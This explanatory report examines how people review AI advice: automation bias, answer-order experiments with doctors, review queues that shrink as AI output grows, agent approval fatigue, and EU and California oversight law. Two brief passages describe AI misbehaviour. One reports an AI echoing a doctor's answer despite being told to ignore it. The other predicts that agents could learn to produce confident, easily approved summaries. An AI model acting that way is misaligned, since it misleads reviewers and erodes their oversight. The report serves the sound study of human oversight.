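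Some of the physicians formed their own view before they saw the AI's answer, but this did not improve their performance. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, these physicians were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Because there were only 48 physicians, this is stronger evidence that forming a view first didn't help than that it did harm.

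In the last block, the physicians could only answer correctly by overruling the AI, and they did so more than half the time. It is harder to tell how many of their mistakes the AI caused, because the researchers had deliberately mismatched the sounds and visual cues in that block, which may have made the cases difficult even without the AI.

These results may differ from Buçinca and colleagues' because a first answer helps only if it is right. A person who sees a pile of rice on a plate has good grounds for doubting an AI that ignores it. A physician who is unsure what a heartbeat sounds like may write down a wrong answer, then find that the AI's wrong answer agrees with it or is at least as plausible.

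The physicians were also poor at noticing that the AI had got worse. Only six of the 48 mentioned it unprompted, and 18 said so when asked directly. So if a reliability label gives the AI's accuracy as 90% and the real figure falls to 60%, the label will falsely reassure reviewers, who can't be expected to correct it from experience.

Software can detect such a drop without relying on anyone's impression. Suppose a hospital tests the AI each week on 20 recordings with known answers, and investigates if it gets six or more wrong. An AI that is right 90% of the time would trigger an investigation in about 1% of weeks, and one that is right 60% of the time in about 87%. Neely recommends testing the reviewers similarly, by planting known errors and measuring how many they catch. The physicians in the study were taking part in an experiment, and he doubts that a claims assessor approving an AI's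 work fifty times a day would do better.

### Whether the doctor or the AI goes first

If the AI is usually better than the reviewer, asking for the reviewer's answer first may lower accuracy as well as take longer. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, compared doctor-first and AI-first orders with 70 American doctors. *AI Consilium* summarises this trial of first and second opinions.

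The doctors had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other group answered first using conventional resources, then pasted their answer into the AI and could revise it. In both groups, the AI could also compare the two opinions, list where they differed and criticise each diagnosis.

| | Conventional resources | AI second | AI first |
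|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 75% | 82% | 85% |
| Average time per case (seconds) | | 688 | 631 |

The differences between the two orders could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps alone, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026). Six doctors in the other group had not followed the instructions. Without them, that group averaged 723 seconds per case and the time difference was also statistically significant, but the researchers ran this comparison only afterwards.

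The AI alone averaged 87%, so a design that led doctors to follow it more closely would raise their scores. The researchers planted no errors in its advice, so the trial can't show which order is safer when the advice is wrong. Among doctors who answered first, though, the score for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12, almost always by one point out of four.

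A doctor who goes first can also influence the AI. The researchers examined how often the AI's own list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 58 cases. It did so in 3% of cases when the AI went first and in 48% when it had received the doctor's answer, even though it had been instructed to disregard that answer. A doctor may take such agreement as independent confirmation when it partly reflects the doctor's own answer. A simple remedy would be for the software to generate the AI's opinion from the case alone and withhold it until the doctor has answered.

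### Two answers, or several smaller questions

An AI can offer its two most likely answers instead of one recommendation and let the reviewer choose. It can also split a question into parts and ask people only about the parts where its confidence is low. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tried both designs with members of the public, using the questions on which GPT-5-mini had the lowest confidence. These questions covered general knowledge, fact-checking, long documents and deception.

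When the AI gave two answers with a short explanation of each, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points where the AI's first choice was right and 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. The researchers observed that people fixed on the first suggestion and discounted the second, even when the second was correct. The design helped when a suggestion shortened the search, for example by giving people something specific to look for in a long text.

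In the other design, the AI divided each question into about nine parts, answered them, and referred any answer with a confidence below 80% to a person. On average, it referred one part in five, or about two per question. The AI then combined all the answers into a final one.

| Kind of question | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Understanding long texts | +25 |
| Very hard academic questions | +18 |
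| Fact-finding by web search | +10 |
| Detecting deception (three sets) | 0 |
| Graduate-level science | −42 |

All these sets together had only 122 scored questions, so each figure rests on a small number. The failure on deception came from how the software divided the questions. When people had to judge whether an AI was acting suspiciously in a conversation about gardening, the software split the task into smaller questions about gardening, and nobody was asked whether the AI was being deceptive. If an insurer split claims in this way, assessors could confirm the date of a leak and the price of a carpet without anyone asking whether the claim is fraudulent.

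The split avoided one weakness of showing two answers, because its benefit did not depend on whether the AI would have been right. But it relies on the AI's confidence to pick out the parts that need a person, and that confidence was a poor guide. On the full set of questions, the best combination of people and AI barely beat the AI alone, with 69.3% of answers right compared with 68.9%. People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, which limits what any such design could achieve with these participants.

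### Advice only where it is likely to help

In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) used software to determine when a person needs advice. Their 1,096 online participants each read short descriptions of 50 criminal defendants and estimated the risk that each defendant would break the terms of pretrial release. One group always saw an algorithm's estimate after giving their own and could then revise it. Another group saw the algorithm's estimate only when it was likely to be better than theirs.

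To make that choice, the researchers trained a second model on 6,250 estimates by earlier participants. They knew whether each defendant had broken the terms, and so whether the person or the algorithm had been closer to the truth. The model learned to predict which was closer from the description of the defendant and the two estimates. If it predicted that the algorithm was closer, the person saw the advice. Otherwise, the person's first estimate stood.

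People in the selective group saw advice on 37% of defendants. The published averages imply that the model showed the advice in about 65% of the cases where it was better than the person's estimate, and hid it in about 80% of the cases where it was not. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the selective group scored 0.622, compared with 0.578 for people who always saw advice and 0.560 for those who never did. A group shown advice at random did no better than those who always saw it, so the benefit came from choosing the right cases.

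People also responded more strongly to advice they saw less often. The selective group adopted the exact advice in 73.5% of cases, compared with 30.5% in the group that always saw it. Noti and Chen call this a scarcity effect, though the selective group's advice was also better on average. Whatever the cause, people could find wrong advice harder to resist when a system shows advice selectively.

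The higher average also doesn't show that the kind of mistake changed. The researchers counted an estimate above 30% as a prediction that the defendant would break the terms. Per 100 defendants, the selective version produced about ten fewer false alarms than always showing advice, but about three more missed cases, where the defendant went on to break the terms. If a missed case does more than about three times as much damage as a false alarm, always showing the advice was better.

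This design saves little time, because the person has to make an unaided estimate in every case before the software can decide whether to help. It does save the effort of considering advice that wouldn't help. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested whether withholding such advice makes people more willing to listen. Their 455 participants made eight decisions about personal finance, giving their own answer first each time. For about half of them, the AI withheld its advice on two of the eight decisions, and participants were told that it deliberately advised only when its advice would be useful.

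Everyone received advice on the last two decisions. People who considered themselves financially skilled adopted it 53% of the time if the AI had sometimes withheld advice earlier, compared with 38% if it had always given it. Among the others, the rate fell from 73% to 68%, a difference that could be due to chance. The self-rated skilled group also reported less mental effort when advice was selective, and the researchers suggest this explains their higher adoption rate.

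The AI's advice in that experiment was always sound, and the software withheld it at random. The results therefore suggest a way to reduce underreliance among people who trust their own judgement. They don't show how those people would respond to wrong advice, and a policy that makes experts more receptive to AI advice in general could also increase overreliance.

### The designs side by side

The experiments used different tasks and different comparison groups, so the sizes of the effects can't be ranked.

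| Design | Compared with | Time cost | When the advice is wrong | When the advice is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy and traffic light | Advice alone | A glance, plus time to check what it marks | Unclear; 7.6 points better over both kinds of case | Unclear; included in the same average |
| Cognitive forcing, meals | Explanation shown immediately | 30 seconds per meal in the waiting version | 19 points better | About 5 points worse |
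| Own view first, heart sounds | AI's answer first | An unaided judgement on every case | 13 points worse in the last block | No sign of a benefit |
| Own diagnosis first | AI's analysis first | About a minute per case, possibly chance | Unclear; 3 points worse on average, possibly chance | Unclear; included in the same average |
| Two likely answers | No AI | Reading two answers and explanations | 5 points better, possibly chance | 17 points better |
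| Subtasks | No AI | Answering about two parts per question | Varies with the kind of question | Varies with the kind of question |
| Selective advice | Advice on every case | An unaided judgement on every case | Hides about 80% of unhelpful advice | Hides about 35% of helpful advice |

Only cognitive forcing has clearly reduced the harm from wrong advice in a direct comparison, and the participants were online workers judging meals. Shaw and Nave's combination of pay and feedback also helped people reject wrong advice, but giving feedback requires knowing the right answer soon after the decision.

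Requiring a first answer in every case loses most of the time that AI saves. Requiring one only on the claims that a signal marks would keep most of that saving. In the earlier example, a light that marks 17 claims in 100 brings the average down to about two minutes per claim, although the assessor still accepts wrong advice on the claims the light misses. Also requiring a first answer on a random sample of unmarked claims would help estimate how many it misses. Sampling 5% of them would add about 24 seconds per claim on average.

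## Human review when AI raises the volume of work

AI lets people produce more code, reports or claim decisions, while the number of reviewers may hardly change. Reviewers can then run out of time to follow up a warning or form their own view, even when nobody decides to check less.

### The arithmetic of a review queue

If output grows by a factor g and reviewers' total hours grow by a factor h, then

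minutes per item = earlier minutes per item × h/g

Suppose a reviewer has 20 hours a week to check 100 drafts, or 12 minutes per draft. One draft in ten contains an error, which takes the reviewer an average of 5 minutes to find. By Lijo's search formula, the reviewer misses about 0.9 errors a week. The writers then start using AI and send 200 drafts a week, and one in ten still contains an error.

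| Response | Minutes per draft | Escaped errors per week |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI, with 100 drafts | 12 | 0.9 |
| Divide the 20 hours evenly among 200 drafts | 6 | 6.0 |
| Check 100 drafts as before and pass the rest unread | 12 or 0 | 10.9 |
| Divide evenly, with errors twice as quick to find | 6 | 1.8 |
| Divide evenly, with errors in only 3% of drafts | 6 | 1.8 |
| Add a second reviewer | 12 | 1.8 |

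When the reviewer divides the same hours among twice as many drafts, the number of missed errors rises more than sixfold, because there are twice as many errors to find and the reviewer misses 30% of them instead of 9%. To keep missing only 9%, the reviewer would have to find each error in half the time. The reviewer could instead keep spending 12 minutes on each draft and let the other drafts wait. The backlog would then grow by 100 drafts a week, and after ten weeks a new draft would wait another ten weeks for review.

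Output can much more than double. METR researcher Kwa (2026) cites Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If reviewing hours stayed the same, 12 minutes of review per change would shrink to a minute and a half.

### Twice the pull requests

Programmers submit a change to shared code as a pull request, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year using AI tools, which the company paid for without limit. By April 2026 the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

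AI may not have caused all of this growth. The researchers compared developers before and after they started using AI, adjusted for changes that affected everyone in the same month, and estimated a gain of about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase happened across all developers at once, and the data can't show how much of it AI caused.

The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times. If each reviewer's hours stayed the same, the time available per pull request would have fallen by about half. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the time per line would have fallen by more than 70%. The company made up the difference mostly with automated review.

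| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading that found nothing wrong. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if reviewers could do only a fixed amount of detailed review and approved the extra work without it.

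Waiting times support this reading. In 2025, as the volume of work outgrew reviewers' capacity, the time from first commit to merge rose to more than 66 hours for the slowest tenth of merged pull requests. That figure later fell, but only because more pull requests skipped detailed human review. Among pull requests that still received it, the slowest tenth took over 73 hours in 2026, up from about 63 before the volume increased.

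A similar shift may be under way elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with AI projects. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI use, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of it. At He and colleagues' company, by contrast, AI-written pull requests were about as likely to get a human review as others of similar size by the same author in the same month. Human review there declined for all kinds of code.

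### What reverts can miss

The company's extra volume did not visibly raise the failure rate. Reverts, which are pull requests that undo earlier ones, made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests at the end of the study than at the start. Reverts per developer rose an estimated 1.4 times, but the number of pull requests rose 1.8 times.

An escaped error shows up as a revert only if somebody notices it, traces it to a particular change and undoes that change instead of writing a fix:

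reverts = escaped errors × share noticed × share undone by a revert

Suppose three errors per 100 pull requests get past review. If the team notices two-thirds of them and reverts half of those, there is one revert. If six errors get past review and the team notices only a third, again reverting half of those, there is still one revert. A company where fewer people read the code could plausibly notice a smaller share of its errors, so a flat revert rate is weak evidence that errors getting past review haven't increased.

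Fast growth can also make the revert rate misleadingly low. If volume triples in a year and an error takes three months to surface, the revert appears in a month with about 32% more pull requests than the month of the error, so the rate understates the problem by about a quarter. The distortion is small for errors that surface within days.

Bug fixes may also indicate errors that review missed. Bug-fix pull requests per developer rose 2.6 times, faster than pull requests in general, but He and colleagues could not tell whether these fixes repaired old defects or new ones in AI-written code. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. The researchers call this link coarse and conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly. A blind audit of merged changes from before and after the increase would be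 a better test.

### From code to released software

If human work delays the extra code written with AI, the increase should shrink before it reaches users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found this pattern in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for sharing code. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. The table gives the estimated effect of adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

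| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The researchers explain the pattern with a model in which AI output and human effort are poor substitutes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, on a scale where zero means that one can't replace the other at all. If the two have equal weight at some stage of the work, and both start at 1, the model gives

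output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code then raises output by 21%, and an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%. The equal weights are an illustration, but output is limited for any weights as long as human effort is fixed.

The estimate doesn't prove that review is the bottleneck. Developers also have to decide what to build and prepare it for release, and AI may write more lines for the same job. But a review bottleneck could protect users, since errors in code awaiting review haven't reached anyone. That protection weakens if a company clears the queue by reviewing less. Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads, so their results don't show whether the released software contained more errors.

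### METR's developer studies

A programmer who asks an AI for code is usually the first to review it, which takes up some of the time saved. In an experiment with tools from early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. Lijo reanalysed the experiment's 246 tasks and found a slowdown of 19% or 24%, depending on how he averaged them, and 34% without an adjustment for chance differences between the groups. Developers did each task only once, with or without AI, so the data are compatible with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of tasks.

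METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with newer tools. The ten returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more). For 47 new recruits, the estimate was 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It now believes AI probably speeds such developers up, so the original slowdown is a poor guide to current tools. Neither experiment shows what happened to escaped errors, and some developers in the second one said the quality of their work depended on whether they used AI.

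### Approving an agent's actions

A reviewer sees a pull request after the work is finished, but an AI agent may ask for approval at each step of a task as it runs commands and edits files. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, does this by default, though users can switch to automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how users' habits differ with experience. In the table, a turn is the work the agent does from when it starts until it next stops.

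| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns the user interrupts | 5% | about 9% |

Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving every action to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong. Of all interruptions, 32% supplied missing context or a correction. But the figures don't show how many wrong actions users stopped. Users may interrupt more often because they are paying closer attention, or because they give the agent harder tasks, on which it goes wrong more often. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start.

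Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

Only 0.8% of actions by these customers' agents appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Reviewers could therefore focus on those actions. Someone with 80 minutes to supervise 1,000 actions could spend less than five seconds on each, or ten minutes on each of the eight that can't be undone. The other 992 would still need some check, because a reversible mistake does harm if nobody notices it. The 0.8% figure also relies on Claude's classification of the actions, and Anthropic could not see what human review took place later in its customers' systems.

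Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current agent design makes it harder for people to oversee agents. Agents produce plans and actions faster than a person can read them. Users with their own work to finish face repeated approval requests and stop reading closely, a problem known as approval fatigue. As the agent does more, users lose track of what it is doing and, over time, lose the skill to judge it. If developers then train new agents on users' approvals, even an approval from a tired user counts as evidence of good work, and agents could learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve.

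This position paper reports no new experiment. Much of its evidence comes from older forms of automation, from chatbots and from programmers' own accounts, and the training loop it describes is a prediction. One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions the user has to follow across a long plan. Anthropic's data suggest that users do adapt, at least by interrupting more, but do not show whether they catch enough mistakes.

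Several of the paper's remedies would reduce the queue. An agent could finish a logical unit of work and present all its changes together, and software could check whatever needs no human judgement. Employers could stop rewarding volume and make sure reviewers don't benefit from approving work. The paper also suggests monitoring whether review times fall while approval rates stay constant. That pattern could indicate fatigue, but by Lijo's formula it could also be a sensible response to a better agent. Planted errors, which the paper recommends, would help tell the two apart.

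### Reviews that reportedly took seconds

Journalists have described two cases in which review was too short for a meaningful check, though both organisations dispute the accounts. ProPublica (2023), in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program called PxDx had flagged mismatches between diagnoses and the tests or procedures billed, and doctors signed the denials in batches. At that speed, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 50,000 hours at ten minutes each.

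Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was simple code-matching software that did not use AI, and that the reviews didn't deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. Patients could still be left with the bill. If Cigna's description is right, the case shows what can happen to human review at high volume, but it isn't evidence about AI advice. In March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of a class action over PxDx go ahead. The judge ruled on whether the patients' allegations could support a case, not on how the doctors had reviewed the claims.

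*'Lavender'* (+972 Magazine, 2024) relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said that an AI system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, and that the military knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. They said officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. This check could not detect when Lavender had wrongly marked a man as a militant.

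The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants. It said the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently. In November 2024 a United Nations special committee criticised Israel's use of AI-assisted targeting with minimal human oversight. Israel does not cooperate with the committee, so the committee's report could not draw on the military's records of how officers reviewed targets.

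### A trial that halved the reading instead

AI can also reduce the number of reviews while leaving reviewers enough time for each. MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial, did this. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. The trial randomly assigned women either to this double reading or to a procedure in which AI software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

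*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, reports on the first 80,000 women. Radiologists made 46,345 readings in the AI group and 83,231 in the standard double reading group. The researchers did not measure the time saved, but at 50 readings an hour it would be about 740 hours.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) later reported the results for accuracy. It counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. The detection rates below are from a position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

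| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers measure escaped errors better than reverts do, because a missed cancer that grows will usually be discovered even if no radiologist looks at the old image again. The measure is imperfect because some interval cancers were not yet visible at the screening. The difference between the groups could be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more. The upper end is just below the 20% increase that the researchers had set in advance as the limit. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI did not make screening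 much worse, but it doesn't prove that AI prevented interval cancers.

The rise in sensitivity is less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.031). Sensitivity can also rise when screening finds growths that would never have done harm. The early results raised that concern because the AI group had 60 cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue, while the other group had 38. In the final analysis, however, sensitivity was higher in the AI group for invasive cancers but not for these early ones.

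Accuracy most likely held up because the software was good at identifying which examinations were worth a second reading. In the early results, the 7% of examinations that scored 10 contained 208 of the 244 cancers found. Radiologists found only six cancers among the 30,464 women with scores from 1 to 7, and a second reading would probably have found few more.

Other features of the trial kept the final decision with radiologists. A radiologist still read every examination and decided whether to call the woman back. The software marked suspicious areas only on examinations with scores of 8 or more, and radiologists looked at the image without the marks first. They did see the risk score from the start, because Lång and colleagues hoped that low scores would prevent false alarms and high scores would prevent missed cancers. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had worked in breast imaging for over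 five years, and only those with more than two years' experience could read alone. The trial tested these features together, so it can't show how much each one contributed.

The trial's design provided another safeguard. Radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide whether to read with or without AI, so they kept practising unaided about half the time. If a hospital used the software for every woman, its radiologists would lose that practice unless it scheduled some unaided sessions. Lång and colleagues warn that reliance on the AI could grow over time, and the trial enrolled women for only 20 months.

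## Who answers for a decision that a person approved

The radiologists in the Swedish trial had enough experience and practice to disagree with the software. Many reviewers have less of both but are still accountable for what they approve. Accountability protects people from wrong advice only if it leads reviewers to check more; otherwise it only determines who is blamed.

### What reviewers expect to answer for

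In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and the psychologist Mark Burdick tested the effect of accountability on students using a flight simulator with an imperfect automated aid. They told some students that they would have to justify either their overall performance or one aspect of it afterwards. Students accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. Accountability for response speed or for the tracking task did not reduce these errors.

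People seem to put effort into what they expect to be asked about. An assessor who has to justify the number of claims closed each day has a reason to close claims, but has a reason to check them only if somebody also asks whether the decisions were right.

Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect when they made professional pilots accountable. One possible reason is that pilots already answer to an employer and a regulator, so the experiment added little accountability. If so, reminding professionals that they are responsible won't achieve much, but changing what their managers ask about might help.

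In *When humans stop thinking*, Le and Kunz ran six experiments with 1,370 people, including 160 service employees. They studied AI complacency, which they define as intentionally neglecting to validate AI output. People who were less accountable for monitoring the AI were more complacent, and so more likely to confirm false information. Complex tasks and heavy workloads made this worse. Holding people accountable for the outcome weakened the link between complacency and a tendency to accept errors.

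Le and Kunz call the lack of accountability the primary driver of complacency. Their experiments can show that it contributes, but ranking it first would require comparable tests of skill, time and the AI's error rate. Two of their main measures, a tendency to make errors and a willingness to oversee the AI, may not match what employees do on a busy day.

Differences in motivation might explain why studies disagree about automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. The four without it all tested experts on tasks from their own field. Some studies of such experts did find the bias, but their evidence was much weaker than in the other studies that found it. The survey suggests that many other participants, such as online workers paid by the task, had no incentive to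 review the advice properly. But experts also know more, so the comparison can't separate the effect of motivation from that of knowledge. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.

Reviewers who are accountable for a decision also lack the immediate feedback that Shaw and Nave's participants received along with their pay. They may learn of an error months later or never.

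### Feeling less responsible

A person can be accountable for a decision without feeling that they made it. Hüholt (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains*, tested this in two experiments with 5,639 people and a real charity donation. Participants could make the decision themselves or delegate it to an AI or another person. They were more willing to delegate to the AI. People who delegated felt less responsible, especially when they had delegated to an AI. When the donation was real, participants also adjusted their beliefs about the AI's ability in ways that could justify delegating.

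Since participants chose whether to delegate, those who did may have felt less responsible from the start. Delegating also differs from reviewing, because a reviewer keeps the final say. But the engineer Mary Cummings argues in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that decision aids can similarly act as a "moral buffer" between people and the consequences of their decisions.

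Hüholt also ran two further experiments, with 393 and 492 people, to test whether people look at an AI's reasons. Participants saw an AI decide either a moral dilemma or a neutral case and could then view an explanation, which most did. People who wanted to defend their existing attitudes were less likely to look, particularly when the AI's decision conflicted with their own judgement. More information would be most useful to a reviewer when there is such a conflict.

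*Computer Says No* (2021) suggests putting decision makers in direct contact with the people their decisions affect, so that they examine the advice more thoroughly. The idea is plausible, but a benefits officer with hundreds of cases a week would have time to meet only a few claimants.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act sets rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including many that screen job applicants or help decide who gets public benefits. Under Article 14, the developer must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

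- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it isn't working properly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Neither article sets a minimum time per case or a share of errors that overseers must catch.

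Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard by itself. The students in Skitka's simulator experiment underestimated their automated aid. They thought it announced about 81% of events, but it announced 94%. They still missed far more of the unannounced events than students without the aid, and warning another group about such misses in advance didn't reduce them. A developer could therefore warn every user about automation bias and barely reduce the mistakes they make when the system fails to flag a problem.

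Article 14 is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some policing and border control. Separate verification is important because Skitka found that two people working as a crew made as many automation errors as one person working alone.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law came into force on 27 July. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, most of the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027. Leaseurope, a trade association, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk systems embedded in products.

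Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. The article allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Under the first two, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

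Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so human involvement can take a decision outside it. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection regulators revised in 2018, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies the system's output without any real influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

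In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores banks use to decide on loans. An insurer that buys risk scores from another company therefore can't assume that an assessor's signature takes the whole process outside Article 22.

### What counts as corroboration in California

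California's SB 947, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, is more specific about what a reviewer has to do. It covers workplace discipline and dismissal and applies from 1 July 2027. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), forbids employers from relying solely on an automated decision system for these decisions. An employer who relies on one "primarily" must direct a person to corroborate the decision. If that person can't corroborate the output, or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it.

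The reviewer can look for other evidence, such as managers' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews or interviews with witnesses. But the statute also allows corroboration from the data that the system collected or used to produce its output, and this may not be an independent check.

Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing a worker because her scanner was idle for 90 minutes. The reviewer opens the scanner log, finds 90 idle minutes and confirms the recommendation. Checking the log would catch an arithmetic mistake, but it wouldn't reveal that the scanner was broken or that she had spent the time helping an injured colleague. To learn that, the reviewer would have to ask her or a witness, which the statute permits but doesn't require.

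Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. A California Legislature analysis from June 2026 describes a version that still required an independent investigation. Workers could also have requested a copy of the last 12 months of their data, but the final law entitles them only to a "meaningful, objective description" of it.

The employer must tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on an automated system, that a human corroborated the output, and whom to contact. The notice doesn't have to say what evidence the reviewer used. The statute doesn't define "primarily", so an employer might argue that the system played only a minor part. In legal proceedings, though, once somebody shows that the employer used a system, the employer has to prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

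The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that an earlier version would also have let workers sue for damages. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review costs an employer $50 in staff time, that penalty alone justifies the review only if the chance of paying it is above 10%. Other consequences, such as punitive damages and legal fees, could make skipping the review more expensive.

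### Blame without control

Making a reviewer responsible can be unfair if the reviewer had little power over the result. Automation researcher Madeleine Clare Elish described this problem in 2019 as a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the system. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) applies her argument to SB 947.

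One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control-room light went out when the system signalled a valve to close, so operators thought the valve had closed when it was stuck open. The operators took much of the blame, though the light had misled them. A claims assessor could be in a similar position if the AI's summary leaves out the clause that matters.

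Making the reviewer bear the whole loss from a missed error gives the reviewer a reason to check, but it also gives the firm less reason to provide time for checking or buy a better tool. Elish's examples do not show how often this happens. Some reviewers do deserve blame, for instance if they had enough time and evidence to find the mistake and signed without looking. A fair inquiry would therefore ask whether a competent reviewer with the same time and information would have caught the error.

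In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do the checking these policies expect. He also argued that the policies legitimise flawed tools. An agency can answer concerns about an inaccurate risk score by pointing out that an official makes the final decision, even if the official can't tell when the score is wrong.

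Green proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public should then be able to review that case before the agency goes ahead. The Swedish screening trial is an example of such evidence and shows that AI with human review can work, but it took several years and involved more than 100,000 women. A small agency could run a simpler test on old cases with known outcomes, as long as its officials didn't know those outcomes.

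The legal boundary between human and automated decisions has a similar weakness. According to Spatola's summary, Ruschemeier and Hondrich argue that the boundary is too simple, because automation bias can distort a decision that is formally under human control. An agency might refuse two people a benefit because of the same wrong score. If a computer issued one refusal and an official approved the other without thinking, Article 22 might protect only the first person, unless the second could prove how little the official did. Ben Wagner, a technology policy researcher, calls such rubber-stamping "quasi-automation".

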